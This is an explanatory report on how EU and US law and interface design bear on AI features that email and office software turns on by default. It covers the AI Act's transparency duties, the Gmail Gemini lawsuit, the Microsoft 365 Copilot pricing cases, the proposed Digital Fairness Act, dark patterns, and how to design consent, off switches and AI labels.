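Article 50 of the AI Act covers transparency. It doesn't regulate whether a feature is on or off by default. A vendor that complies with Article 50 may still lack a legal ground under the GDPR.

Two duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act matter to an account holder, and both fall on the provider, the company that puts the AI system on the market under its own name. Article 50(1) requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. Article 50(2) requires them to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Article 50 also covers emotion recognition, deepfakes and published text on matters of public interest, which are mostly irrelevant to somebody reading their own inbox.

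The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference.

According to the guidelines, interaction means a two-way exchange with a "genuine conversational or responsive character". One instruction and one reply are enough, so "Help me write" qualifies, as does a question about anything in the inbox that Gemini answers with generated text. Text auto-completion, spam filters, automated translation and searches that retrieve information without generating anything do not qualify. A vendor can therefore offer inline suggestions without telling the writer that they come from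 AI, at least under Article 50(1).

The guidelines do not say whether an automatic thread summary is an interaction. They exclude tools whose users see an output but can't respond to it, and they don't count one-off feedback as interaction, so a button for marking a summary as bad probably makes no difference. But they also say the AI can start an exchange. A plain summary card probably falls outside Article 50(1), while a card that invites follow-up questions falls inside it.

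Providers can skip the disclosure if the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission would limit this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. One of its examples is an internal assistant for trained staff who know that they are using AI. A consumer mail service can't assume that its users know this, because they include children and elderly people. The same drafting tool might therefore need a disclosure in a personal account but not in a company that has trained its employees.

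A single prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. A sentence in the terms and conditions, a vague reference to an "assistant", or a general statement that a website uses AI is not enough.

### Which writing aids need a mark

The marking duty exempts AI that assists with standard editing and AI that doesn't substantially alter the user's input. The guidelines apply these exceptions to spelling and grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing, translation and transcription. They require marks on AI-generated summaries and on rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning". Gmail's summaries may therefore need a mark under Article 50(2) even if they need no disclosure under Article 50(1).

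Rewriting tools are hard to classify because the guidelines are not quite consistent. Their general definition puts a change outside standard editing if it materially affects the "meaning, style or intent" of the text, so a change of style alone could be enough. But their example of rewriting that needs a mark involves changes to structure and meaning as well as style. If someone asks for a blunt paragraph to be made more formal without changing its points, the general definition suggests that the provider must mark the result. The example makes that less certain, but a cautious provider would mark it anyway.

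Inline suggestions raise a similar problem. The guidelines exempt very short outputs such as single words, but "auto-completion" appears only among the exclusions from Article 50(1). A tool that proposes whole sentences generates text, and the guidelines treat mixed human and AI writing as synthetic content. They don't explain how a provider should mark one accepted sentence in a paragraph the user typed.

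The guidelines exclude internal analysis that extracts and structures data but does not summarise it. A CRM feature that copies a phone number from an email signature into a contact record would probably need no mark, while one that summarises the customer's last ten emails would. An exemption for business applications covers only strictly technical output that stays inside the organisation, such as engineering designs, so it would hardly cover a summary of a customer's complaints.

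| Feature | Must the provider disclose the interaction? | Must the provider mark the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar correction | Probably not | No |
| Inline suggestion | No | Not for single words; unclear for whole sentences |
| Automatic thread summary | Probably not, unless the user can reply to it | Yes |
| Rewriting a paragraph on request | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, if it goes beyond minor polishing |
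| Draft written from an instruction | Yes, unless obvious | Yes |
| Contact details copied into a CRM record | Probably not | Probably not |

Even where the duty applies, the account holder may see nothing, because a visible label is optional. The mark has to be readable by software, such as a hidden watermark or metadata, and the provider must make a detection tool available to anyone who wants to check. Article 50(2) was written mainly for people who come across AI content later and wonder where it came from, so it does little for someone who wants to know whether the software has just read their mail.

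A voluntary code of practice covers how to do the marking. Under the code, providers should generally use several layers of machine-readable marks, according to Faegre Drinker. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that companies that sign the code can rely on it to show compliance, while those that don't may face more requests for information. The code doesn't cover the duty to disclose an interaction, and the examples of exempt writing aids are in the guidelines.

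All these duties apply as of 5 December 2026. Article 50 took effect on 2 August. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that generative systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). An older summariser that carried no marks in November could therefore be in breach now.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the European Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also supplies the underlying general-purpose model. Gemini in Gmail fits that description, whereas a CRM vendor that uses another company's model would normally answer to a national authority.

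### Thele v. Google

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to have a legal ground for processing personal data. People who object to a default-on feature have to find a more specific law that it breaks and show a court that it harmed them. The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google*, the Gmail lawsuit of November 2025, have so far had trouble showing harm.

ClassAction.org's *Google Hit with Data Privacy Lawsuit After 'Secretly' Turning On Gemini AI* summarises the original complaint, filed in a federal court in California on 11 November 2025. The complaint alleged that Gemini was opt-in until Google turned it on for everyone in Gmail, Chat and Meet, its messaging and video call services. It argued that this gave Google access to "literally every email and attachment" in users' accounts, which could reveal their finances, health, religion, politics and family life.

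The plaintiffs relied on laws including the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which restricts eavesdropping on communications; the state's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which prohibits using computer data without permission; and the federal Stored Communications Act, which protects messages held by service providers. They wanted to represent everyone in the United States whose private messages Gemini had tracked after the change.

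In January 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026), Google argued that the plaintiffs could not identify any of their own messages that Gemini had opened, let alone misused.

Judge Noel Wise agreed on 7 July 2026. Under Article III of the US Constitution, a person can sue in federal court only if they have standing, which requires a concrete injury. The plaintiffs had described only what Gemini "could have" obtained, which was not enough. Wise wrote that they had not observed Gemini using their data, "for example, via targeted advertisements, personalized suggestions, or other changes in their services".

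The plaintiffs also lacked standing to seek an injunction ordering Google to change its behaviour. According to Wen, the court found no "real or immediate threat" of future harm, particularly because they could remove any risk by disabling the feature.

Wise gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their dismissed complaint, and on 18 August MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported that they had done so. The amended complaint accuses Google of secretly enabling Gemini to scan emails, messages and video chats, and of turning the feature on by default while presenting it as opt-in.

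The July ruling concerned standing and did not hold that activating Gemini by default was lawful, so a vendor that cites it as approval of its default is reading too much into it. The court did not need to decide whether Google changed the setting as alleged, whether leaving it on amounts to consent, or whether Gemini's processing would break any of the three laws.

This reasoning means that poor notice can protect a vendor in court, because it is difficult to prove that a feature has read something when it works in the background and leaves no visible sign. A summary card is evidence that the software processed a particular thread. A plaintiff with a screenshot of one might get past the objection that defeated the first complaint, but would still have to persuade the court that having software read the thread was an injury.

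The reasoning on injunctions is less convincing as a general approach to defaults. Anyone who sues over a setting already knows about it and can turn it off, while people who don't know about it remain exposed but are unlikely to sue. Article III's standing requirement also doesn't bind state courts, so similar claims could fare differently there.

### Quiet changes to terms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, does not have to wait for an individual to prove harm in this way. Section 5 of the FTC Act allows it to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, its staff warned AI companies that they may break the law if they start using people's data for AI training or sharing it with others and inform them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms or privacy policy.

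The FTC was already applying this principle in 2004, when it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rented it to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The settlement barred it from applying such changes to data it already held unless customers opted in. In 2023 the FTC made a similar complaint against the genetic testing company 1Health, which had widened its data-sharing policy without notifying existing customers.

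A vendor is most at risk if the new default breaks a promise it has made. If its help page says that AI reads messages only after the user turns it on, and an update then turns it on for everyone, the FTC could call the old statement deceptive. The FTC's case is much weaker if the vendor never made such a promise and announces the feature clearly. New terms are also easier to defend if they apply only to future messages than if they cover ten years of stored mail.

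The 2024 warning is staff guidance, not a binding rule, and individuals can't sue under Section 5. How much it deters vendors depends on whether the FTC brings cases. Consumer law on manipulative design can also apply to how a vendor presents a change, even when the terms are accurate.

### One summariser in Munich and San Diego

Suppose an American company launches a thread summariser today in its free email service and turns it on for everybody. The summary appears in a card headed "AI summary". The company deletes the summary when the user closes the thread, doesn't learn from the mail, and provides a switch that controls only the summariser. Jonas uses the service in Munich and Carmen uses it in San Diego, both for personal mail.

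In Jonas's case, the feature processes personal data and the company is the controller. The company can't rely on consent, because he hasn't done anything to give it. The contract ground is weak, since he signed up for email. The company's best argument is legitimate interests, and its short retention and separate switch help. But it would have to explain why a "Summarise" button wouldn't serve the same purpose, what it does about messages from his doctor, and how the feature fits with Germany's rules on the secrecy of telecommunications. Asking him when he first opens a long thread would be much safer.

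Under the AI Act, the card probably needs no disclosure unless Jonas can ask it questions. If he can, the heading should be enough, provided it is prominent. The summary text needs a machine-readable mark from the first day because the system is new. If Jonas's employer owned the mailbox, his click would carry little legal weight. The employer would need its own legal ground and might have to negotiate with the works council.

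Carmen's position depends mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to larger companies. The Act generally doesn't require her consent in advance. The company must tell her what it collects and why, and it must ask her before using the data in ways that aren't reasonably necessary and proportionate to purposes she would expect. The Act classes the contents of email as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient, and it lets consumers limit some uses of sensitive data. That right applies only if the company uses the data to infer characteristics about her, so it may not cover a plain summary.

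No one has to label the summary for Carmen, because California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. The company should check its old privacy policy and help pages for any promise to ask her permission before turning on AI features. If it finds none and the launch notice is clear, it can probably turn the summariser on for her, although *Thele* has not settled this. If Carmen sued, the card above her messages would at least show that the software had read them.

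## Introducing the feature without pressure or concealment

After deciding how a feature starts, a vendor still has to tell people about it, and can do so in ways that leave them little real choice. A dark pattern, also called deceptive design, is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Researchers and regulators have drawn up many overlapping lists of them. In 2024 Colin Gray and colleagues merged ten of these lists into an ontology, a structured set of definitions that designers, researchers and lawyers can share.

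A few of its entries closely fit AI features, though many, such as fake countdown timers in online shops, have little to do with them. A bad default is a preselected setting that works against the user's interests. Nagging means interrupting people repeatedly with the same request. Visual prominence means using something distracting to draw attention away from what the user came to do, such as a glowing AI button beside a plain grey "Reply". Obstruction means making a task harder than it needs to be, to discourage people from finishing it. A common form is adding steps, as when a user can accept a feature with one click but has to go through three menus to refuse it.

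These definitions leave room for judgement. A default-on feature is a bad default only if it works against the people who get it, and a single announcement of a new feature isn't nagging. How a vendor introduces a feature can also matter more than whether it is on by default. A summariser that is off by default but prompts people every morning to turn it on may pressure them more than one that is on by default and has an obvious off button.

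### How software pushes AI features

*Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) documents how companies were adding AI to software that people already used without it. The three human-computer interaction researchers noticed AI icons appearing in their own tools in early 2024. That September they began collecting examples systematically, and over four months they gathered 90 screenshots and descriptions from 53 programs and apps. Some came from colleagues, friends and family, and others from social media and open calls on Mastodon, made through an account with just over 1,000 followers.

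The researchers accepted only features that companies explicitly presented as AI, in products that had previously worked without generative AI. They grouped examples that seemed to use the same strategy and gave each strategy a tag, such as "takes up space" or "unremovable". They then reapplied the finished tags to the whole collection to check that they could identify each strategy reliably, and compared the results with Gray's ontology.

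Many of the products gave AI the best space on the screen. In Notion, a program for notes and databases, AI features filled nearly a third of the toolbar. Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in two side toolbars, the menu bar, a tooltip and a prompt, and again whenever the user selected text. People who opened Photoshop saw a pop-up inviting them to "explore the power of generative AI", and when they closed it, a tooltip suggested the same feature. Beignon and colleagues class this kind of repetition as nagging.

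Other designs got in the way of older functions. Notion users could open the AI assistant by accident with the space bar, while other commands required a slash. Qwant, a French search engine, put a large box of AI-generated answers above its search results, so people had to scroll further to reach the results. The researchers compare this to "adding steps", a label others had mostly used for privacy settings.

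Some companies also turned on AI features without asking users, and the features were hard to remove. The sports app Strava added AI comments to people's workouts with no way to turn them off. Notion put an AI summary field in every new database, and users could delete any other field but could only "ignore" this one. In other products, the only way to refuse was a button with wording such as "maybe later", which suggests the user will give in eventually.

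The study also covers how companies present AI. Sparkle icons and mauve gradients suggest magic, while names such as Copilot and Companion suggest a helpful colleague. People can't tell from either what a feature does or when it fails. Qwant promised a "flash" answer that appeared long after the ordinary search results.

The collection cannot show how common these designs are. It leans towards American software that the researchers used every day, and people who answered their calls for examples probably sent in designs that had annoyed them. Beignon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is not representative, so they give no counts or percentages. They also didn't test whether the designs changed what users did, or compare them with how companies had promoted earlier, non-AI features. The screenshots date from 2024, and some of the products have changed since.

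Their main concern is environmental, because more AI use requires more energy and hardware. They object to companies forcing adoption, but do not argue that companies intended harm. They also concede that the designs are not deceptive in the usual sense, since people know they are using AI. That concession applies better to a large, colourful button than to a background feature that users may not know exists.

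### Prominent buttons and hidden settings

The study's most useful finding for a product team is that products made AI buttons easy to notice but often made it hard to opt out of AI training. Companies gave the buttons colour, animation and several places on the screen. Many of these companies used people's data to train AI models, and where users could refuse, the software did not tell them so and often placed the setting among many others. On X, turning off training took five steps.

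This contrast is less affected by the weaknesses of the sample because it compares two parts of one product. It also undermines vendors' common defence that they keep data settings out of the way so the interface stays simple. That is hard to believe of a vendor that advertises the AI feature in six places.

A prominent button is acceptable because it lets people see that a feature exists, and hiding both the button and the data setting would leave them worse informed. A vendor can instead make the setting as easy to find as the feature, for instance by linking to it from the menu that opens the assistant. An auditor can check this by counting the clicks needed to start using a feature and the clicks needed to stop it from using data. Gmail's summaries would do badly on this test, because they appear without a click but take several to turn off.

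### Microsoft 365 and the plan without Copilot

Concealment is easier to measure when an AI feature raises the price. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans in Australia, which are home subscriptions that include Word, Excel and Outlook. The annual price of the Personal plan rose 45%, from A$109 to A$159, and the Family plan rose 29%, from A$139 to A$179. Existing subscribers would pay the new price from their next renewal.

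A year later Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft in the Federal Court over its messages to about 2.7 million subscribers whose plans renewed automatically. The ACCC alleges that two emails and a blog post falsely implied that these subscribers had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. They could also have switched to a "Classic" plan, which kept their existing features at the old price, without Copilot. According to the ACCC, Microsoft deliberately left this plan out of its messages, and subscribers could find it only by selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

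The regulator illustrates this with a subscriber who paid A$109 in April 2024. The subscriber received an email about the AI features and the new price in January 2025, and another a week before renewal in April, then paid A$159 without knowing that the Classic plan existed. On this account, Microsoft gave notice of both the AI and the price well in advance, but subscribers lacked the information they needed to refuse the AI and keep the software.

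If the allegation is right, the design is a clear case of obstruction, because people had to start something they didn't want to do before they could find the option they might have wanted. The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, pointed out that many people depend on Microsoft's programs and would not cancel lightly.

Soon after the case began, Microsoft accepted that it "could have been clearer" about the plan without AI, in a statement quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. It emailed subscribers to express regret, described the cheaper plans, and offered refunds to eligible subscribers who switched. iTnews cited an estimate that the refunds could cost up to A$175 million if a large share of customers claimed them. Subscribers who did nothing stayed on the plan with Copilot, so the remedy also depended on people switching away from the default.

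Microsoft's regret is not an admission that it broke the law. The ACCC has asked for penalties and compensation, which are for the court to decide. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit from the conduct, with a limit based on turnover if the court can't work out the benefit.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation on 29 July 2026. It is examining how Microsoft marketed its 365 plans, not how Copilot works (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). British subscribers got Copilot at no extra charge until their next renewal, when Microsoft moved them to a more expensive plan unless they opted out. An annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without it. Microsoft no longer offers the plans without Copilot, called Classic,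 to new customers. The CMA suggests that Microsoft did not make these plans obvious to existing customers.

These cases show which facts interest consumer regulators, but a product team shouldn't cite them as rulings on how to introduce AI, because opening an investigation is not a finding either. A subscriber who unknowingly paid A$50 more can point to a loss, which the plaintiffs in the Gmail lawsuit could not do when the court dismissed their first complaint. Regulators will find it harder to quantify the harm from a free feature that is just as difficult to refuse.

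### What the Digital Fairness Act would cover

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed more specific rules in its Digital Fairness Act. The act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 law against misleading and aggressive selling. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new regulation would keep the directive's substance, including its rules on misleading omissions. A vendor in the EU that hides a cheaper plan without AI therefore already risks breaking the law, and would still risk it under the new regulation.

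The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can still change the proposal. As drafted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Under the timetable cited alongside comments by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) in *Digitalregeln*, it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

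Under the general rule in Article 10, companies could not design or operate online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or that is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act, an existing EU law, has a similar rule, but only for online platforms. Article 10 would apply to every company that deals with consumers through an online interface, including mail providers and makers of document software.

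The rule could also apply to free services, such as email. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the draft treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects.

Part III of Annex I adds a blacklist of ten designs that would be unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator would not have to prove that a design had misled anyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, says they include pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, also lists fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Commission could extend the list without a new law.

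Article 17 would require companies to let people turn off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks (counts of consecutive days of use) and certain interactions with AI. The requirement would apply when a company designed the feature to have that effect or could reasonably have foreseen it. It might cover an AI companion that keeps giving users reasons to continue a conversation, but probably not an email thread summary, which is meant to help people finish with their mail sooner.

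The provisions on AI agents are narrower than their name suggests. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, describes them in *Digitalregeln* as rules for shopping agents, meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. They might affect an email assistant that could renew a subscription by itself, but not one that only drafts replies.

The proposal covers only dealings between businesses and consumers. An employee whose company turns on an AI feature in a work account would generally have to rely on data protection and employment law.

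| Practice | Would the proposal reach it? |
|---|---|
| Free summaries in a personal mailbox, on by default, with clear notice and an easy switch | Probably not |
| A pop-up that keeps asking after the user has refused | Yes, through the blacklist |
| Deliberately complicated steps for refusing an AI feature | Yes, through the blacklist |
| A paid AI add-on that is already ticked at the checkout | Yes, through the blacklist |
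| An AI button that dominates the toolbar | Only if it is likely to manipulate people or distort their behaviour (Article 10) |
| An AI companion likely to encourage compulsive use | Probably, but the company would only have to provide an off switch (Article 17) |
| An assistant that makes purchases | Yes, through the rules on AI agents |
| An AI feature that an employer turns on in work accounts | Generally not |

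The proposal would therefore regulate how companies push AI features more than whether the features are on by default. A regulator could argue under Article 10 that a particular default manipulates people, especially if the company hides the off switch. That argument would be hard to make about a free feature that many users like and can easily turn off.

Enforcement would be stronger than it is now. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission could investigate some of the largest cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Article 29 would also prohibit designs that undermine the new digital rules, so a company would struggle to comply with Article 17 if it hid the off switch.

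### The dispute over off switches

The Commission considered making companies disable addictive features by default for everybody. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, the Commission rejected this in its impact assessment partly because it could disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, Ströbele Romero (2026) reports a simpler reason from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy. Virkkunen said such features can harm adults too, but many adults like them, for example the streaks that keep people exercising or learning a language. The off switch would have to be "very visible".

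Critics reply that this leaves the work to users. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, had already asked for addictive design to be off by default in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), before the Commission published its proposal. Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, said it wasn't enough to shift responsibility onto users and expect them to turn features off. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies could use an off switch to defend a manipulative design.

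Of the respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in. That weakens the claim that consumers would resent the change, but the figure leaves out everyone who opposed EU action, so it doesn't represent Europeans in general.

Virkkunen's example is a good reason to keep streaks available, but a weak reason to turn them on for everyone. People who like streaks could turn them on if the app told them the feature existed. The concern about business models explains the Commission's choice better, because companies would lose the users who never change a setting.

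Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in the Parliament, predicted that Article 17 would produce another "stupid cookie banner", with people having to accept or refuse a list of features whenever they open an app. The comparison also applies to opt-in, because cookie banners come from a rule that requires consent. Companies that had to keep every feature off by default would have a strong incentive to keep asking people to turn it on. Whichever default the law required, people would also need the protection that the blacklist is meant to provide against repeated requests and needlessly complicated refusals.

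### Switches that control too much

Even an off switch that is easy to find can pressure people to leave AI on if using it also disables unrelated features, as Gmail's does. Microsoft created a similar problem in some versions of Office. Where a program had no separate checkbox for Copilot, subscribers could disable Copilot only through a privacy setting that also controlled text predictions in Word, suggested replies in Outlook and automatic picture descriptions.

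Tying spelling checks to an AI setting is especially hard to justify. Word processors checked spelling for decades before they contained generative AI, and some people, including many with dyslexia, can't write comfortably without a spelling checker. If refusing AI summaries also turns off the checker, these people may accept the summaries just to keep it.

Vendors have some reasons for combining functions. A long page of switches confuses people, and newer spelling and grammar checkers may use the same language model as the drafting tool, so the vendor can't always separate them cleanly. But a vendor can keep a simple dictionary-based checker for people who refuse the model. It would miss some errors, such as "form" for "from", and the vendor should say so. A sensible rule is that anything that worked before the vendor added AI should keep working, perhaps less well, for users who refuse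 the AI.

Some people object to AI in general and would rather have a single switch than hunt for every new feature. Micro.blog has such a switch, and HubSpot's general AI setting does much the same for administrators. In February 2026, Mozilla added a "Block AI enhancements" switch to Firefox that blocks current and future generative AI features, along with the pop-ups that promote them. Users who want translation but no chatbot can manage the features individually instead.

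Covering future features is probably the most valuable part of such a switch. Without it, someone who has turned off five AI features has to check the settings again after every update. But deciding what counts as AI is difficult. Few people who turn off "all AI" want their spam filter to stop, and a blind user might not expect to lose automatic picture descriptions.

The best arrangement is probably a global switch with a separate control for each feature beneath it. The vendor should list what the global switch covers before users confirm, and let them turn individual features back on. If the switch stops the features but not the use of people's data for training, the vendor has to say so, since many people would assume it stops both.

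### A procedure for notice, refusal and withdrawal

The following procedure assumes a summariser in a personal email account that asks before its first use.

1. **Ask when the choice makes sense.** The software waits until the user opens a long thread, and doesn't process the thread before the user answers. A pop-up at login would interrupt people who have come to do something else.

2. **Say what the feature does with the messages.** For example: "Summarise long threads? We will process the messages in each long thread you open and delete the summary when you close it. We won't use them to improve our products." The vendor must adjust the wording if any of this is untrue. It should put details behind a link, but not facts that would change many people's answer, such as training on their mail.

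3. **Show every option, with its price.** If the feature makes a subscription dearer, the notice lists the plan without AI beside the plan with it and lets the user choose either there. Nobody should have to start cancelling to find the cheaper plan.

4. **Make refusal as easy as acceptance.** "Turn on" and "Don't turn on" have the same size, colour and number of steps. The vendor avoids "Maybe later" unless there is also a permanent refusal. If the user closes the notice without answering, the feature stays off.

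5. **Remember the answer.** A refusal applies on all the user's devices and survives updates. The feature remains in an ordinary menu for anyone who changes their mind, but the software stops advertising it. The vendor may ask once more if it changes something that could have caused the refusal, for example by moving the processing onto the user's own device.

6. **Put the off switch beside the output.** Each summary has a menu with "Turn off summaries", which takes effect at once. The same control also appears in the settings, under a name that people would search for.

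7. **Explain what withdrawal does.** The software stops processing new threads, removes the card and deletes stored summaries. If the vendor can't undo something, such as an improvement it has already made using the person's mail, it says so before the user turns the feature on and again when they turn it off. Spelling checks, sorted tabs and other functions keep working.

8. **Ask again before using messages for something new.** The vendor asks about each new purpose separately, such as training or automatic replies, and keeps the old feature running if the user refuses.

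For a feature that is on by default, such as a spelling checker that runs on the user's device, a short notice and a separate off switch should be enough. Stopping people to ask about every minor function would produce the banners that van Sparrentak fears. In a workplace, the notice should also say whether the administrator turned the feature on and whether the employee may turn it off.

Some people will refuse in a hurry and never return to a feature they would have liked, as vendors may point out, and a menu entry won't reach all of them. Repeated prompts would reach more but would also wear down people who meant to refuse, and the vendor couldn't tell from the clicks which of them had changed their minds.

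Before release, someone outside the product team should go through the whole procedure with a new account and an old one, refuse the feature, install an update and check that it is still off. They should then turn it on and off again and note everything else that stops working. The old account matters because an update may treat a setting from before the feature existed as agreement.

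## Showing when the AI is reading, suggesting or acting

Someone who agreed to thread summaries in March may not remember in June which messages the software reads. A notice at first use explains what a feature does in general, while an AI indicator should show what the feature is doing now or what it did to a particular email. A single icon can't show that for every action, from reading a message to sending one.

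### Five degrees of involvement

| Degree | What the user needs to know | When | AI indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background reading | Which messages or files the software reads, why, and what it keeps | Before the first reading, and whenever the user wants to check | Text label in the notice and settings; activity log |
| Suggestion | That the words come from AI and are not yet in the text | While the suggestion is on screen | Faint type with an icon; source link for any fact taken from elsewhere |
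| Summary | That AI wrote it, and which messages it covers | As long as the summary is visible | Text label; source links |
| Edit | Which words changed, and how to restore the old ones | Before accepting the change, and later while old versions exist | Tracked change under the AI's name; activity log |
| Outward action | What will leave the account, who will get it, and in whose name | Before it happens, with a receipt afterwards | Confirmation; activity log |

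Reading in the background is the hardest to show because nothing on the screen changes. An icon that stayed lit all day would be accurate, but users would soon stop noticing it. A more useful signal is a log of which threads a feature processed, when and why it processed them, and anything the vendor kept. Vendors may hesitate to offer one because it would give users the evidence that the plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* lacked.

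The faint type of an inline suggestion already shows that the words are only a proposal. When the suggestion contains a fact from somewhere else, users also need to see where that fact came from. If the software proposes a price while Maria writes to Tom, she should be able to see whether it came from this week's quote or last year's.

Source links do the same for summaries. Maria could click the line about Lena's sick leave to open the message where Tom mentioned it. But links don't show her what the summary left out, so the card should also state what the AI read, for example "12 messages, attachments not read".

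Word processors have long been able to mark edits clearly with tracked changes, which show deleted and inserted words in place. The software has to record the AI as the author of the change. If it records the user instead, the document's history will show that the user wrote words they may only have glanced at. A CRM record needs an equivalent label beside each field, such as "job title taken from an email signature, 3 December".

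Only outward actions should always require the user's confirmation, unless the user has set up that exact action in advance, as with an out-of-office reply. The confirmation should show the actual message and recipients, because users can't tell from "Allow the assistant to continue?" that a reply is going to the wrong person.

A single feature can read, suggest and act. For example, an assistant that reads a thread, drafts an answer and sends it needs the indicator for each step.

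### What people understand from a sparkle

The most common AI icon is a small four-pointed star or a cluster of them. Google used one in 2016 for a document-finding tool, standardised the design in 2023, and had nearly 100 icons containing it by 2024. *All That Sparkles Is AI*, by Google researchers Pozos and Schmidt, describes how they and their colleagues then tested whether people understood the star. They ran several studies with a total of 2,000 participants in eight countries, chosen to be representative of the population.

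In the first study, participants saw icons with no sparkle, a sparkle alone, or a sparkle combined with another symbol, both on their own and inside an interface. A single sparkle was enough for participants to recognise AI in Google products. The second study used Google Travel, where the icon marks AI-generated search results. Participants again connected it with AI but had no consistent idea of what AI was. They couldn't tell, for instance, whether the software had analysed existing data or written something new. They mostly wanted to know whether they could trust the information. In a third study, a microphone with a sparkle conveyed a spoken exchange with AI better than a plain microphone did.

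Pozos and Schmidt conclude that the icon signals AI but often doesn't convey what kind of AI or what will happen after a click. They give no percentages, so "recognised" could mean a modest majority or nearly everyone. Google was also testing its own symbol, and asking people about an icon doesn't show whether they would notice it unprompted.

Kate Kaplan of the usability consultancy Nielsen Norman Group got a less favourable result. Her participants agreed that the sparkle stood for something a little special, but their interpretations were "widely and wildly varied", according to the passage quoted in The Digital Insider's *The Proliferation and Problem of the ✨ Sparkles ✨ Icon*. The two findings may be compatible, because someone can learn that a star in Gmail means AI and still be puzzled by the same star in an unfamiliar program. Google's researchers also found that the surrounding interface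 matters.

Companies that write design rules for their own products draw different conclusions. ServiceNow's *Identifying AI content* tells designers that users "instinctively" associate the sparkle with AI, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's interviews. Cloudscape (2024), Amazon's design system for web applications, calls the sparkle the consolidated symbol for generative AI and recommends following the convention to speed up recognition. Atlassian's *Icon* asks designers to pair an AI icon with a clear text label and not to use the icon alone where its meaning isn't obvious. Atlassian's rule fits the research best, because a label such as "Summarise this thread" tells users what the feature does and a star alone doesn't.

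ServiceNow also distinguishes "opt-in indicators", which mark buttons that start an AI interaction, from indicators that mark AI-produced content. Neither group covers a default-on feature that reads in the background, because the user presses no button and may never see any output. Despite the name, an opt-in indicator such as a sparkle on a button shows only that pressing the button will involve AI, not whether the software has already read the user's messages.

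Beignon and colleagues found many vendors using a glowing star to promote AI features. If a vendor uses the same star to show that a feature is running, users can't tell an advertisement from a status message. A product team should reserve one symbol, in a plain colour, for showing activity.

### Whether people notice a label at all

*Towards Real Smart Apps* (2023) catalogued how 255 AI features in smartphone apps responded to users. It classed the feedback from 97 of them as minimal, meaning imperceptible, trivial or late. Users of these features could discover a mistake only when the final result looked wrong. The apps predate the spread of generative AI through office software, so the share today could be quite different.

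Even a visible label can go unread. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people on a research campus to read news articles while a camera tracked their eyes. Each person read twelve articles of roughly 250 to 300 words in three sessions. The first session had no labels. In the other two, half the participants saw a one-line statement above each article, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool". The other half saw a paragraph that listed the AI's tasks, said that a human had reviewed the text and gave an address for reporting errors.

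The researchers told participants to read the disclosure before the article, but six of the 40 said afterwards that they had missed or skipped it in at least one session. People clearing their inbox get no such instruction, so they would probably miss or skip a similar line above an email summary more often.

The researchers left those six people out of the analysis, and had usable eye-tracking data for 30 of the rest. Readers with the one-line label spent about 19% longer with their gaze fixed on the page than readers with the detailed label, and made about 18% more eye jumps between points. But neither group rated the reading as more effortful, and their pupils, which widen with mental effort, were about the same size. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short label makes people wonder what the AI did but doesn't tell them, so they search the article for clues.

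That explanation is plausible but not established. The measurements cover the whole article, including the label, and the groups were small enough that a few slow readers could affect the results. The one-line label made a clear difference to gaze time, compared with no label, only for lifestyle articles. The participants also reported unusually good knowledge of AI.

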